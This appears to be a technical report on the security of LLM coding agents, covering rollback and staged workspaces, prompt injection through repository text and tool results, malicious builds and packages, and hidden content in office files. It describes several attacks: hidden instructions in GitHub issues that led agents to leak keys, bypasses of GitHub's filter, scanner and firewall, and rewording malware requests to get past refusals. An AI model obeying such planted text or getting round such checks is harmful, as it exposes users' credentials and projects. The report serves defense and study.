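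Many harnesses offer checkpoints, which let a user return to an earlier point in a session, but they differ in what they restore. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that removing recent turns from the conversation undoes neither a file change nor a network request. It cites work in which checkpoints of the system itself restored local files where rewinding the conversation had failed. A checkpoint that records only the editing tools' changes would miss a file deleted through the shell. Restoring can also undo too much. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed problems reported with 12 agent frameworks and found complaints that Cursor's undo function had reverted the work of unrelated agents.

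Delayed deletion lets people recover data if they notice the mistake before the delay ends. A desktop recycle bin works this way for files deleted by hand. A hosting company could do the same by making deleted storage unavailable at once but keeping the data for a week. With a delay like that, PocketOS might have had a short outage instead of two days without its data.

Anthropic's Claude Cowork lets users connect a folder in one of three modes: read-only, read and write, or read and write without deletion. The last mode would stop many of the clean-up accidents described earlier, but the agent could still empty a file by overwriting it with nothing. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, harmful writes were slightly more common than deletions (44 versus 39 percent), and they included files cut to zero bytes. A folder connected in this mode therefore still needs older versions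 of its files stored somewhere else.

Symbolic links can also undermine a folder restriction. Anthropic notes that the software has to follow a link to its target before checking whether the path is allowed. Otherwise, a link inside the permitted folder can lead the agent outside it.

### Workspaces that hold changes back

A system can keep the agent's changes separate from the original files until someone accepts them, instead of restoring files after an accident. Most proposals use copy-on-write. The agent sees what looks like its own copy of the whole folder, but the system copies a file only when the agent first changes it and shares the rest with the original folder. Accepting the changes, called a commit as in git, applies them to the original files, while rejecting them leaves those files as they were.

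*Aegis OS* (2026) reports that setting up such a workspace takes 0.71 to 6.28 milliseconds for projects of 100 to 1,000 files on a Mac file system. Its agents can edit, delete and roll back freely in their own copy, but need approval to commit to the real project. *Sandlock* (2026) offers similar workspaces on Linux, where a user can commit, discard or set aside the changes. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) applies the idea to design files, databases and other material poorly suited to git's text-based methods.

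Speed is a poor indicator of whether anyone will catch a harmful change before committing it. To test whether such changes get caught, Zhong and colleagues used YoloFS, a Linux file system they built for agents. When an agent deletes a file, YoloFS hides the file from the agent but leaves the original in place. After each command, it takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can go back to any earlier snapshot, but only the user can commit.

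The researchers wrote 11 small projects in which an ordinary command did hidden damage. For example, a code formatter deleted documentation, and a packaging command deleted the source files. Claude Code without YoloFS let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, the same agent noticed and undid the damage in 8 tasks without being told to look for it. In the formatter task, it saw the deleted files and returned to the earlier snapshot before reading the script that had caused the problem.

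In the remaining three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. For example, it considered it normal that a deployment script had deleted the source folder after copying it. The originals were still safe because nothing had been committed, but the outcome now depended on whether the user would notice, which the experiment did not test. A real session might change hundreds of files, and a tired user may approve a long list of changes as carelessly as a long series of prompts. The test projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made an unexpected deletion easier to spot.

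YoloFS did not make ordinary work harder. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99 percent of the time with YoloFS and 98 percent without it. Users had to step in 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9, because changes inside the project no longer needed advance approval. In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, YoloFS was about as fast as the normal file system, apart from taking 3.5 extra seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. But it runs only on Linux, so it would not have helped the Windows and Mac users in the earlier cases.

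Office documents need a different kind of review, since a person can learn almost nothing from a line-by-line comparison of a workbook. *StagedWorkspace* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) keeps a record of pending changes to a project folder and shows them in a form suited to each type of file. On 57 file-editing tasks, agents scored higher when they could inspect these changes before submitting their work. The scores measure the quality of the finished files, not how often a user would catch or reverse a harmful edit.

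### What no rollback reaches

All these methods restore only data that the user controls. They can't retrieve an email from someone else's inbox or make a recipient forget a password. YoloFS lets the agent change files and deals with the changes later. But because a leak can't be undone, by default it asks the user before a program reads anything in the home folder.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over long periods, notes that actions in outside services, such as payments and sent messages, often cannot be literally undone. The best available remedy is a second action that compensates for the first, such as a refund. Only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any rollback mechanism.

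Rolling back an agent can worsen the damage outside the system being restored. Suppose an agent pays a supplier $500 and then crashes, and the harness restores it to a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent has no record of having paid, so it pays again. Banks and other services normally guard against this by ignoring a second request with the same reference number. A conventional program would resend the old number, but a language model writes the request from scratch and may make up a new number, so the bank treats the request as a new payment.

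Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code's checkpoints, a simulated bank and the open model Qwen3-32B in place of Claude. All 10 trials with a restored checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, while 10 trials without one produced none. If the agent consults a supplier's service after paying, a dishonest supplier could exploit this by sending back a reply that makes the agent crash, and so collect the money twice.

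The same problem affects single-use approvals. In another test, the agent received a manager's approval to delete one customer's data and used it. After a rollback, the agent held the approval again, and an insider could direct it to delete a different customer's data. Both attempts to reuse an approval this way succeeded when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the server kept its own list of used approvals. The list must be kept outside the agent, where a rollback cannot erase it. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a security study of checkpoints in agent systems, similarly concludes that restoring an agent's saved contents is not enough for safe recovery.

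Some systems try to avoid the problem by delaying outside actions. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent's local changes in a temporary copy and holds its outgoing actions in an outbox until the system has checked the task as a whole. This works well for an email that can wait ten minutes, but less well when the agent needs an answer before it can continue. An airline, for example, issues a booking number only after it has received the request.

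## Instructions hidden in code, comments and tool results

An attacker can carry out a prompt injection just by putting instructions where the agent will read them, such as in the supplier's spreadsheet from the earlier example. The attack requires no flaw in the harness and no access to the user's machine. The attacker can use it to steal a password, and a rollback cannot undo that theft.

### Why a model can mistake data for an instruction

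A program that queries a database can send the command and the user's data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. A language model, however, receives instructions, files and command output as one long text. The harness labels the parts, for instance as a user's message or a tool's result, and developers train models to be skeptical of instructions in tool results. But the labels are part of the same text, and a model follows them only because of its training, which is not fully reliable.

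Written warnings can also fail to stop hidden instructions. In *Comment and Control*, Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined an official Google workflow that placed outsiders' comments under a separate heading and warned the model that they were untrusted. A comment written by the researchers still made the agent disclose a credential.

An agent can't ignore every instruction it finds in a file, because many are legitimate. A project's README, its introductory document, may include an instruction to run a setup script before the tests, and a competent agent will follow it. An attacker could write the same instruction for a malicious script, and the agent can't tell from the wording whether the author had the right to give it.

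### Who can write what the agent reads

Bouras and colleagues list five places in a repository that can carry injected text. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) studies text that outsiders can add on GitHub, mainly issues (bug reports and requests), pull requests and comments. The table combines both sources.

| Text | Who can write it | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
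| README | Maintainers, and contributors whose changes they accept | When the agent looks up how the project works |
| Agent instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md | The same people | Automatically, at the start of a session |
| Skill | The same people, or the publisher of a downloaded skill | Its description at the start, the rest when a task matches |
| Comment in source code | Contributors, and the authors of any code the project includes | When the agent opens the file |
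| Issue, pull request or comment | In a public repository, normally anyone with a GitHub account | When the agent sorts, reviews or works on it |
| Command output | Whoever wrote the program, its test data or a page it downloads | After the command runs |

A trustworthy tool can still return text that shouldn't be trusted. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and then loads a README containing malicious instructions into the model's input. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes researchers using calendar invitations to pass hidden instructions to Google's Gemini. Office and PDF files also have places where instructions can be hidden.

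The location of the text affects how often the agent obeys it. Bouras and colleagues placed the same instructions in five locations while an agent repaired small Python projects. The instructions were for a plausible step that the repair didn't need, such as running one of the project's own utilities. Even with permissions tailored to each task, the agent carried out the extra step in 11 of 15 runs when the text was in AGENTS.md, compared with 7 of 15 each for a README and a skill, and 4 of 15 each for a source comment and test output. These are small samples from one small model, qwen3.5-flash, but the order makes sense because agents are meant to follow instruction files. *GitInject* (2026), which tests attacks on agents in automated workflows, reports a similar case in which an attack recovered a key once the same instruction was placed in GEMINI.md, the instruction file for Google's agent.

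People often can't see the text that an agent receives. GitHub doesn't display HTML comments, which are notes written between special markers. A maintainer who reads an issue in a browser doesn't see these notes, but an agent usually gets the raw text, which includes them. Fendley and colleagues describe another way to get around human review, in which the attacker posts something harmless, waits for a maintainer to approve it and then edits it before the agent reads it.

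### From planted text to a harmful tool call

In July 2026, someone opened an issue in the public repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. It looked like a routine report of a startup crash. Nakibly and Babo found an HTML comment in it addressed to the agent the project uses to spot duplicate issues. According to the comment, the agent was in maintenance mode and its only task was to run a system check.

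In an attack like this, opening the issue can start the project's agent automatically, and the harness puts the full text of the issue into the model's input. If the model treats the story as true, it outputs a request to run a shell command. The hidden text gave the correct name of the agent's shell tool, which the attacker must have looked up in the project's public workflow files. The harness checks the request against its rules and runs the command if the agent has general permission to use the shell. In this case, the command would have written a disguised copy of the workflow's GitHub key to a place where a later step could publish it.

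Every component except the model would have worked as designed. Nakibly and Babo did not test live systems, so it is unclear whether Google's agent followed the instructions. None of the five models they tried offline followed them.

### Instructions that outlast the session

An injected instruction normally disappears when the session ends, but it lasts longer if the agent saves it somewhere the harness will load it again. Anthropic says this can happen in the product's memory, CLAUDE.md files, the user's connected folders and the saved state of scheduled agents.

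Suppose a stranger hides a comment telling an agent to record in CLAUDE.md, as a project convention, that all new code should use a certain package. The agent adds one line to an ordinary file in its workspace. At the start of the next session, the harness loads that line alongside the project's real instructions, with no sign that a stranger wrote it. The line stays in CLAUDE.md even if someone deletes the original comment, and if the agent commits and pushes the file, colleagues' agents load it too.

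When the harness condenses a long session, the summary may similarly keep a stranger's request but omit where it came from. In one attack from *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks on agents, the attacker exploits the agent's expectation of context resets by claiming that one has occurred and asking the agent to read attacker-chosen files before continuing.

Helper agents can also give injected text more authority than it should have. A helper that reads a suspicious page and returns only a few facts protects the main agent from the page's wording. But Anthropic warns that if the main agent trusts a helper's report more than a raw web page, it will also put more trust in any injected instruction that gets into the report.

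Planted text also tends to stay online. Nakibly and Babo found 43 hidden attacks in issues and pull requests, and 34 of them were still intact on November 10, 2026. Only one of the attacked projects had removed an item. Maintainers had closed some of the others, but closing an issue doesn't delete its text, so an agent that searches old issues can still read it.

### What an automatic agent's credentials add

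GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, runs a workflow when a chosen event occurs, such as someone opening a pull request. Many projects now use an agent in such a workflow to review code or sort issues. The agent often runs with nobody there to approve its actions, and the workflow typically holds one key for paid access to the model and another for acting on the repository.

In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan published attacks on three of these agents. He developed two of the attacks with researchers from Johns Hopkins University. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces his write-up. The name plays on "command and control", the channel an attacker uses to direct hijacked machines. These attacks used GitHub as that channel, both to send instructions to the agents and to retrieve the stolen keys.

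Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review inserted the title of each pull request directly into the model's prompt. Guan wrote a title that told the agent to run commands, and the agent published the project's keys in a comment as if they were a security finding. Google's Gemini CLI Action read instructions from an issue and its comments, then posted its own key publicly.

The attack on GitHub's Copilot agent needed an unwitting helper. Someone with access to the project had to assign the issue to the agent, but that person saw only a harmless request because the instructions were in an HTML comment. GitHub had also added three defenses outside the model, and Guan got past all of them:

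- A filter removed keys from the agent's shell, but other programs running beside the shell still held them.
- A scanner looked for keys in outgoing commits, but recognized them only in their usual form.
- A firewall limited the agent's network access, but had to allow GitHub, where the agent put the keys in a pull request.

An outsider who opens an issue normally can't read a project's keys or write to its repository. The agent can often do both, so a successful injection lets the outsider act with the agent's access. GitHub reduces the danger by withholding secrets from workflows that run on pull requests from outsiders' copies of a project, but some projects override this default.

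According to ThreatCluster, Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity, paid Guan $100 and blocked the command he had used. Guan replied that another command could get the same keys. Anthropic also said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", which is a serious limitation in a product that reads strangers' pull requests. Google paid $1,337. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it and paid $500.

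The problem extends beyond the three agents. Fendley and colleagues, who include Guan, built a program that finds vulnerable workflows and writes an attack for each one. They report 4,174 GitHub workflows that an attacker could hijack. They call a workflow hijackable if an outsider's text reaches the prompt, credentials are available while the agent runs, and the agent has tools that can read and disclose them. These conditions match the lethal trifecta, and the workflows run without anyone watching.

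Removing the agent's tools does not always prevent attacks through hidden instructions. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) describes workflows in which a later script acts on the model's answer. For example, Nakibly and Babo found an issue in a Microsoft repository with a hidden instruction for the project's classifier to mark the issue as approved. If a workflow relies on that answer alone, an attacker can get past the check even if the model runs no commands.

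### How often attackers try

Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, most of them from June to September 2026, for text that GitHub hides from readers. They used two models to pick out text aimed at AI agents, removed anything that came from a project's own templates and reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand. Of the 2,281 items left after this review, 43 were attacks, or about one for every 3.3 million items searched. Most of the others were messages from projects to their own agents.

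Of the 43 attacks, 19 were meant to steal secrets, 16 to make the agent do something else for the attacker, and 8 to forge the agent's verdict. Eleven came from one account that asked agents to promote its projects. Another 19 targeted repositories belonging to six large technology companies. Some of those may have been security tests, because six of the 43 sent data to services that researchers often use. The count leaves out attacks in plain sight and attacks in source code or instruction files, so the true number is higher.

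The search also shows that injections are hard to filter automatically. The second model labeled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but the reviewers confirmed only 32. They found 11 more among items that the model had labeled as merely steering what an agent writes. Removing every HTML comment would have stopped all 43, but many projects use hidden comments to coordinate their own agents. Nakibly and Babo recommend removing hidden text written by outsiders and keeping hidden text written by the project's members and bots.

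Attackers could also copy those legitimate messages. In 10 projects, hidden markers recorded approvals or skipped checks, and anyone who can comment can type the same marker. Nakibly and Babo saw no attacker copy a real marker, and they did not check whether the programs that read the markers verify who posted them.

### How often attacks succeed

Anthropic has published the lowest failure rates. It reports that about 0.1 percent of single injection attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. The success rate was 5 to 6 percent after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts each try based on earlier responses. The second figure is more relevant to a public repository, where an attacker can keep opening issues and may be able to read the agent's replies.

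Anthropic also commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each on the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on July 17, 2026. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft or fraud. Anthropic did not see the scenarios in advance.

| Agent and model | Permission setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
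| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Claude Code, average of Anthropic's latest models | No permission checks | 0.09 percent |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83 percent |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03 percent |

The Claude models resisted nearly all of the attacks without auto mode, so their results provide little evidence of how well auto mode stops injections. The Codex results are more informative, since Auto-review stopped about two thirds of the attacks that succeeded without it. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the figures, so the Codex results may be out of date.

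There could also still be some risk despite zero successes in 720 runs. The runs repeated 72 scenarios ten times each, which gives less information than testing 720 different scenarios. If the 72 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, attacks could still succeed in up to about 4 percent of scenarios, at 95 percent confidence. Some scenarios used tools that returned text and others had the agent operate a browser through screenshots, but Anthropic gives no separate figure for poisoned files in a repository.

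*Beyond the Payload* (2026) reports tests from August 2026 that placed attacks in a project's configuration file or test file and varied the wording of the user's request. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Agent and model | Configuration file, standard request | Configuration file, vague request with typing errors | Test file, standard request in one task |
|---|---|---|---|
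| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 31.0 | 37.5 | 51.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 25.0 | 32.5 | 45.0 |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 11.8 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6 | 14.3 | 12.5 |

The harness seems to matter as well as the model, since attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded far less often in OpenCode than in Codex. In the test-file task, the agents warned the user in only about 3 to 10 percent of runs. Attack success rates also depend strongly on the task, and were much lower in another test-file task, at 2.6 to 17.5 percent.

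*LivePI*, from May 2026, tested five models against attacks delivered through a link to a repository. The attacks succeeded in all four cases against four of the models, and in two of four against Claude Opus 4.6. Attacks by email succeeded in 2 to 20 percent of cases. Four cases per model are too few for a precise rate, but they show that a model that resists most attacks through email or web pages may still be vulnerable to attacks through repositories.

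In the most recent independent test, Nakibly and Babo gave their 43 real attacks to five models and recorded which tools each model tried to use, without running anything. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast model, followed 8 of the 43, mostly while acting as an agent that sorts issues. GPT-5.6 Terra and three Claude 5.5 models followed none. Developers are likely to choose a cheap model for sorting every new issue, so the weakest model may read the most text from strangers.

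An agent that resists an attack can still fail to do its work. Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer in 22 of the 43 cases, and Sonnet 5.5 gave none in 16. An outsider could therefore stop such an agent from handling an issue by hiding text in it. Each model had only one turn per attack, so the test may miss attacks that develop over several steps.

### When the user delivers the attack

In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, described earlier, the employee pasted in the attacker's prompt, and the keys were exfiltrated in 24 of 25 runs. This 96 percent success rate is not comparable with the 0.1 percent on Gray Swan's benchmark because the two tests measure different things.

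Checks based on the user's intent compare the agent's action with the user's request. If a user asks for a bug fix and the agent, after reading a README, tries to send keys to an unknown address, the two don't match. In the phishing exercise, the action matched the request because the pasted request included sending the keys. The harness can determine which account submitted a message, but not who wrote it or whether the user read it closely. Anthropic says a human contractor would have followed the same script.

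A check can catch this attack only if it applies regardless of what the user asked for. Anthropic concludes that the reliable defense is to block the outgoing connection and keep the agent from accessing the key file. It later announced that the reviewer in auto mode will never approve sending secrets to outsiders, even if the user asks for it. But the reviewer is a model, and this rule helps only if the reviewer recognizes the action as a leak.

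After the exercise, someone at Anthropic shared the working prompt on the company's Slack for discussion. A colleague pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the team added a distinctive string to the thread to check whether any of them had read it.

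## Builds, packages and project settings that run code

Building a software project means running code that other people wrote, normally with the user's permissions. An agent that follows the setup instructions correctly still starts that code, so a project can do harm without deceiving anyone. A hidden instruction, by contrast, works only if the model, or the user who pastes it in, takes it for a genuine one.

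### Where a build runs other people's code

Most projects depend on packages, bundles of ready-made code that a program called a package manager downloads from a public registry. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A package can include an install script that the package manager runs during installation, so the package's author can run commands on the computer before anyone has used the package. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) points out that no mainstream package manager treats installation as a security-sensitive operation.

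A project's tests also run code, as in the earlier pytest example, and so do its build files, which list the commands for a build. Hooks are commands that run automatically at certain moments, such as after every edit, to tidy the formatting. The harness runs its hooks whether or not the model would have chosen to.

*Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes malware that used several of these routes at once. It replaced a project's test command with its own program and added a setting that made the VS Code editor run the program when someone opened the folder. It also left an instruction for AI agents to run the program, but a developer without an agent could still start it by opening the folder or running the tests.

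Before coding agents, developers usually glanced at an install command before running it, and might have noticed a misspelled package name or an unfamiliar web address. *Setup Complete* tested how well agents catch these problems. The agents were far better at catching bad package names than bad sources, and installed packages from untrusted registries almost unconditionally. An attacker can therefore keep the correct package name and change only where the agent downloads the package from.

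### Settings that took effect before the user agreed

Claude Code reads a settings file from the repository so that everyone on a team gets the same setup. Anyone who can change the repository can change this file. Claude Code therefore asks users whether they trust a folder when they first open it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let a project's settings take effect before the user had answered. In the simplest case, a developer copied a repository to review a proposed change and started Claude Code, which ran a hook that an attacker had put in the settings.

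Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, describe three flaws that they reported to Anthropic in the same period for the security company Check Point:

- **Hooks.** A test hook opened the calculator without a separate request for approval.
- **Tool servers.** A project can list helper programs that connect the agent to outside tools, along with the commands that start them. The same project's settings could approve those programs in advance, so the calculator opened on top of the unanswered trust question.
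- **Redirected requests.** A setting could change the address to which Claude Code sends its requests to the model. Each request contains the user's access key, and Claude Code sent several before the user had answered, so an attacker's server would have received the key.

The redirected requests involved no command, so a check on commands would have missed them. The damage could also spread beyond one machine, because an attacker with a stolen key could read and delete files that colleagues had stored in the same online workspace.

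In Anthropic's account of the hook flaw, the hook ran before the trust question appeared, but in Donenfeld and Vanunu's test it ran just after the user accepted. Anthropic doesn't name the people who reported the three flaws it describes, so these may not be the same three that Donenfeld and Vanunu found.

Anthropic says it fixed each case by delaying reading and running the project's settings until the user accepts the folder. Donenfeld and Vanunu describe the hook fix as a clearer warning, and say the other two fixes prevent tool servers from starting or requests from being sent before the user consents. Anthropic finished the last fix in December 2025.

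Users still have to decide whether to trust the folder, often before they have read anything in it. Donenfeld and Vanunu observe that developers think of settings files as passive data and rarely review them as carefully as code. They recommend looking through these files before opening an unfamiliar project.

### A repository with nothing obvious to find

Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), of Mozilla's AI security team 0DIN, demonstrated an attack that continues after the user has agreed to work on a project. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, published on June 25, a developer asked Claude Code to get a newly copied project running. The agent installed the required packages and tried the program, which stopped with an error message naming the command that would initialize it. The agent ran that command, which started a script that looked up a value in the domain name system, the internet's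 address directory, and ran the value as a command. This gave the attacker a remote connection with the developer's permissions.

The agent trusted the setup notes, the error message and the script, and the script relied on a record that the attacker controlled. Hall and Engelbrecht call this indirect prompt injection, but the agent was still doing the task it was given. The user wanted the project running, many legitimate programs need initializing, and a person who followed the same notes would have had the same result.

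The final command wasn't in the repository, so inspecting the repository would not have revealed it. The attacker could also replace the command at any time without changing the project. The lookup resembled ones computers make constantly, so it would have looked ordinary on a network monitor, and the developer saw only two routine lines about setup.

The repository contained a script that ran whatever text it received, and a reviewer can object to that without knowing what the text will be. Hall and Engelbrecht's claim that no scanner would ever catch the attack is therefore too strong. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) is more accurate in concluding that scanners and reviewers had little to flag. The demonstration has no success rate, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often.

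Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show users everything a setup command will run, including what its scripts download. For this to work, the harness would have to run exactly the text it displayed. If it downloaded the text again, an attacker could supply a harmless version for the preview and a malicious one to run.

### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes write code that depends on a package that doesn't exist. The installation usually fails, but if an attacker has registered the invented name, the package manager installs the attacker's package. Security researchers call registering these names slopsquatting. It takes little effort, because anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a new user's first upload.

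Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. In the November 2026 version of the study, which corrects earlier figures, 3.6 to 5.0 percent of the packages the models mentioned did not exist. Commercial models averaged 5.2 percent in a comparable 2024 study, so they have improved little. Open models have improved more, from an average of 21.7 percent in 2024 to 4.8 percent for DeepSeek's model, the only open one in the new study.

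All five models invented 104 of the same names, so one registration could reach users of every model. So far, few such names have been taken. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 were registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. If models suggest the registered names about as often as the others, roughly one package mention in 2,000 would be an invented name that someone has since registered:

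4.5% × 1.1% ≈ 0.05%

Most of those registrations may be harmless, since Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 of them and some people register names to protect others. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

These rates come from models answering questions without tools. An agent can look up a package before installing it, which Churilov says could eliminate invented names. But an agent that only checks whether the package exists will also accept the attacker's package. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested this with two Llama models that developers can run locally. Their detector raised 179 flags, often for the same few names (36 were for "pil"), and half were for names already registered on PyPI.

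That half probably overstates the danger. It includes names such as "skimage", which is the correct name for importing the package scikit-image in code. Churilov removed 26 names of this kind from an earlier list of shared inventions. Such a name is risky only if the agent tries to install a package under it, because someone else may own that name.

### Malware that used the victim's own AI tools

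In August 2025, attackers compromised Nx, a build tool with about six million installs a week. The break-in did not involve an AI agent. *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's account for the Nx team, reports that the attackers put shell commands in the title of a pull request, and an automated workflow ran them. This let the attackers steal the token that Nx used to publish on npm. They then released malicious versions, which stayed available for four hours.

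An install script in these versions searched the computer for credentials and uploaded them to a public repository under the victim's GitHub account. It also looked for installed AI tools, including Claude Code and Google's Gemini. If it found one, it ran the tool with permission prompts switched off and asked it to list files likely to hold secrets. The request reached the harness as if it came from the user, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise.

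The AI tools contributed little to the theft, because the malware's ordinary code took most of the credentials directly. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025) found 2,349 different secrets in the uploaded data. The malware tried to use AI tools on 366 systems, but a tool wrote the requested list on only 95 of them. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that the tools led to stolen files in under a quarter of cases, and that the roughly 20,000 files taken this way contained fewer than 100 different working secrets.

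Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests that Wiz examined, and more refusals followed when the attackers reworded their requests as an authorized security test. Almost a quarter of the attempts with Gemini failed because the tool could not leave its workspace. The workspace limit is more dependable than refusal because it doesn't require the model to recognize a request as malicious. The refusal rates are for models from mid-2025, and attackers have had time to try other wordings since.

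More than a day after GitHub had removed the repositories containing the uploaded data, almost 90 percent of the leaked GitHub tokens in Wiz's sample still worked. Attackers used such tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted more than 6,700 of these repositories, and GitGuardian counted 10,767. A user who discovers a theft like this has to cancel every exposed credential as well as remove the package.

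### What each defense stops

These attacks enter at different stages, so no one precaution covers them all.

| Defense | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions and lockfiles | A malicious new release of a package the project already uses | A package that was malicious when the project first added it |
| Disabled install scripts | Code that runs during installation, as with Nx | Code that runs when a test or program loads the package |
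| Builds without credentials | Theft of the user's keys and passwords | Damage to files, and harmful code built into the finished program |
| Builds without a network | Stolen data leaving, and commands arriving as in the 0DIN demonstration | The same damage, and code that waits until the program runs elsewhere |
| Signed packages and skills | A substitute from someone who cannot sign as the publisher | Harmful content from the publisher, or from an attacker who controls the publisher's release process |
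| Reviewed skills | Scripts and instructions that the reviewer recognizes as harmful | Content that the skill downloads later, and harmful text that looks innocent |

Pinning means naming an exact version of a package instead of accepting the newest. A lockfile records the exact version of every package in a project, including the packages those packages need. A project with an older Nx in its lockfile would have kept that version during the attack. But an agent that hits an installation error may try to fix it by updating everything, which replaces the safe versions. Waiting a day before accepting any new release would also have avoided the malicious Nx versions, but it would delay security fixes by a day.

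Disabling install scripts would also have blocked the Nx malware, though some legitimate packages need their scripts to finish installing. It would not have helped in the 0DIN demonstration, where the agent ran the harmful script with a separate command after installing the packages.

A build first needs the network to download its packages. A practical approach is to download them with install scripts disabled, then block network access before building or testing. The block has to cover DNS lookups too, or the 0DIN script could still receive its command. A sandbox can enforce this even if the model misjudges the project.

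A package signature helps only if something checks it. Nx's genuine packages carried provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built. The malicious ones did not, which helped the Nx team recognize them as fakes, but npm installed them anyway. Nx has since stopped using publishing tokens of the kind the attackers stole. It now requires a person to approve every release, and its own tools check provenance when they run the latest version of Nx.

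### Why a code audit misses the text

A skill from a public registry contains scripts and instructions for the model, and either can be malicious. A reviewer can examine the scripts much like any other code, but the instructions are harder to judge because they can cause harm without containing a harmful command.

*Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026) studies skills with innocent-looking text that makes an agent more likely to invent a package name and try to install it. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) studies the same attack in files that hold a project's coding rules, and uses an automated search to find effective wording. Someone who checks the skill or rule file for malicious code will find none, because the malware is in a separate package that the attacker registered under the invented name.

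Anthropic points out that any outside resource developers connect to an agent may run harmful code and may also put harmful text in front of the model. Pinning versions, verifying signatures and reviewing source code address the harmful code but not the text. In Anthropic's example of the GitHub connector, the malicious README might not have existed when the connector passed its malware checks.

Tools that run on someone else's server are even harder to audit. A user can read a local tool's code and keep it from changing, but a remote tool's operator can change its behavior at any time after the user has approved it. Anthropic recommends trying out tools from outside its own reviewed directory with fake data, in a setting where a malicious tool could do little damage.

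Claude Code and Cowork can also inspect what a tool returns before the model receives it. Anthropic says a small, fast model can do this. Inspection slows the agent and will miss some attacks, but Anthropic prefers it to checking the logs later because, if a poisoned result leads the agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorized request.

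## What a document can carry into an agent

Hostile text and code can also arrive in an ordinary document, and people routinely open documents from strangers whose programs they would hesitate to run. When an agent opens the supplier's spreadsheet from the earlier example, it usually receives text that a conversion tool has extracted from the file, rather than the grid that Excel displays. That text can include things the user never saw and omit some of what they did see.

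### What the files contain

Word, Excel and PowerPoint files (.docx, .xlsx and .pptx) are ZIP archives containing XML, a text format that labels each piece of content. A Word file stores its main text, headers, footnotes, comments and styles in separate parts, and other files in the archive record how those parts fit together.

The format stores content separately from the rules for displaying it. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a budget whose total is stored as 1,000,000. The cell's number format divides by a thousand, so Excel displays $1,000. Six of the seven spreadsheet tools Li tested returned 1,000,000. Companies often use such formats to present figures in thousands, so mistakes can happen without an attacker. For example, an agent that reads 1,000,000 under the heading "in thousands" might report a billion.

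Each page of a PDF has drawing instructions that place character codes at particular positions. The font turns each code into a shape on the screen, while a separate table turns it into a letter for searching and copying. Liu and Ming point out in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) that the PDF standard doesn't require the shape and the letter to match. A page can therefore display one word while a tool extracts another, even if the file has no hidden text.

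The table lists what a person may not see in each format and which parts can do something when a program opens the file.

| Format | Often out of sight | Active parts |
|---|---|---|
| Word | Hidden, white or tiny text; comments and tracked changes in some views; image descriptions; text boxes off the page; file properties | Macros, linked templates and pictures, embedded objects |
| Excel | Hidden sheets, rows and columns; comments; values under merged cells; stored values that differ from the displayed ones | Macros, formulas, links to other workbooks, data connections, embedded objects |
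| PowerPoint | Speaker notes, hidden slides, text outside the slide, image descriptions, names of shapes | Macros, linked media, embedded objects |
| PDF | Invisible, covered or off-page text; hidden layers; replacement text for screen readers; metadata | Scripts, actions that start on opening, attached files, links |

Most hidden content is benign. Li examined 2,229 public Office files and found speaker notes in 71 percent of the presentations, hidden text in 7 percent of the Word documents and hidden sheets in 6 percent of the workbooks. Users who were warned about every hidden item would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

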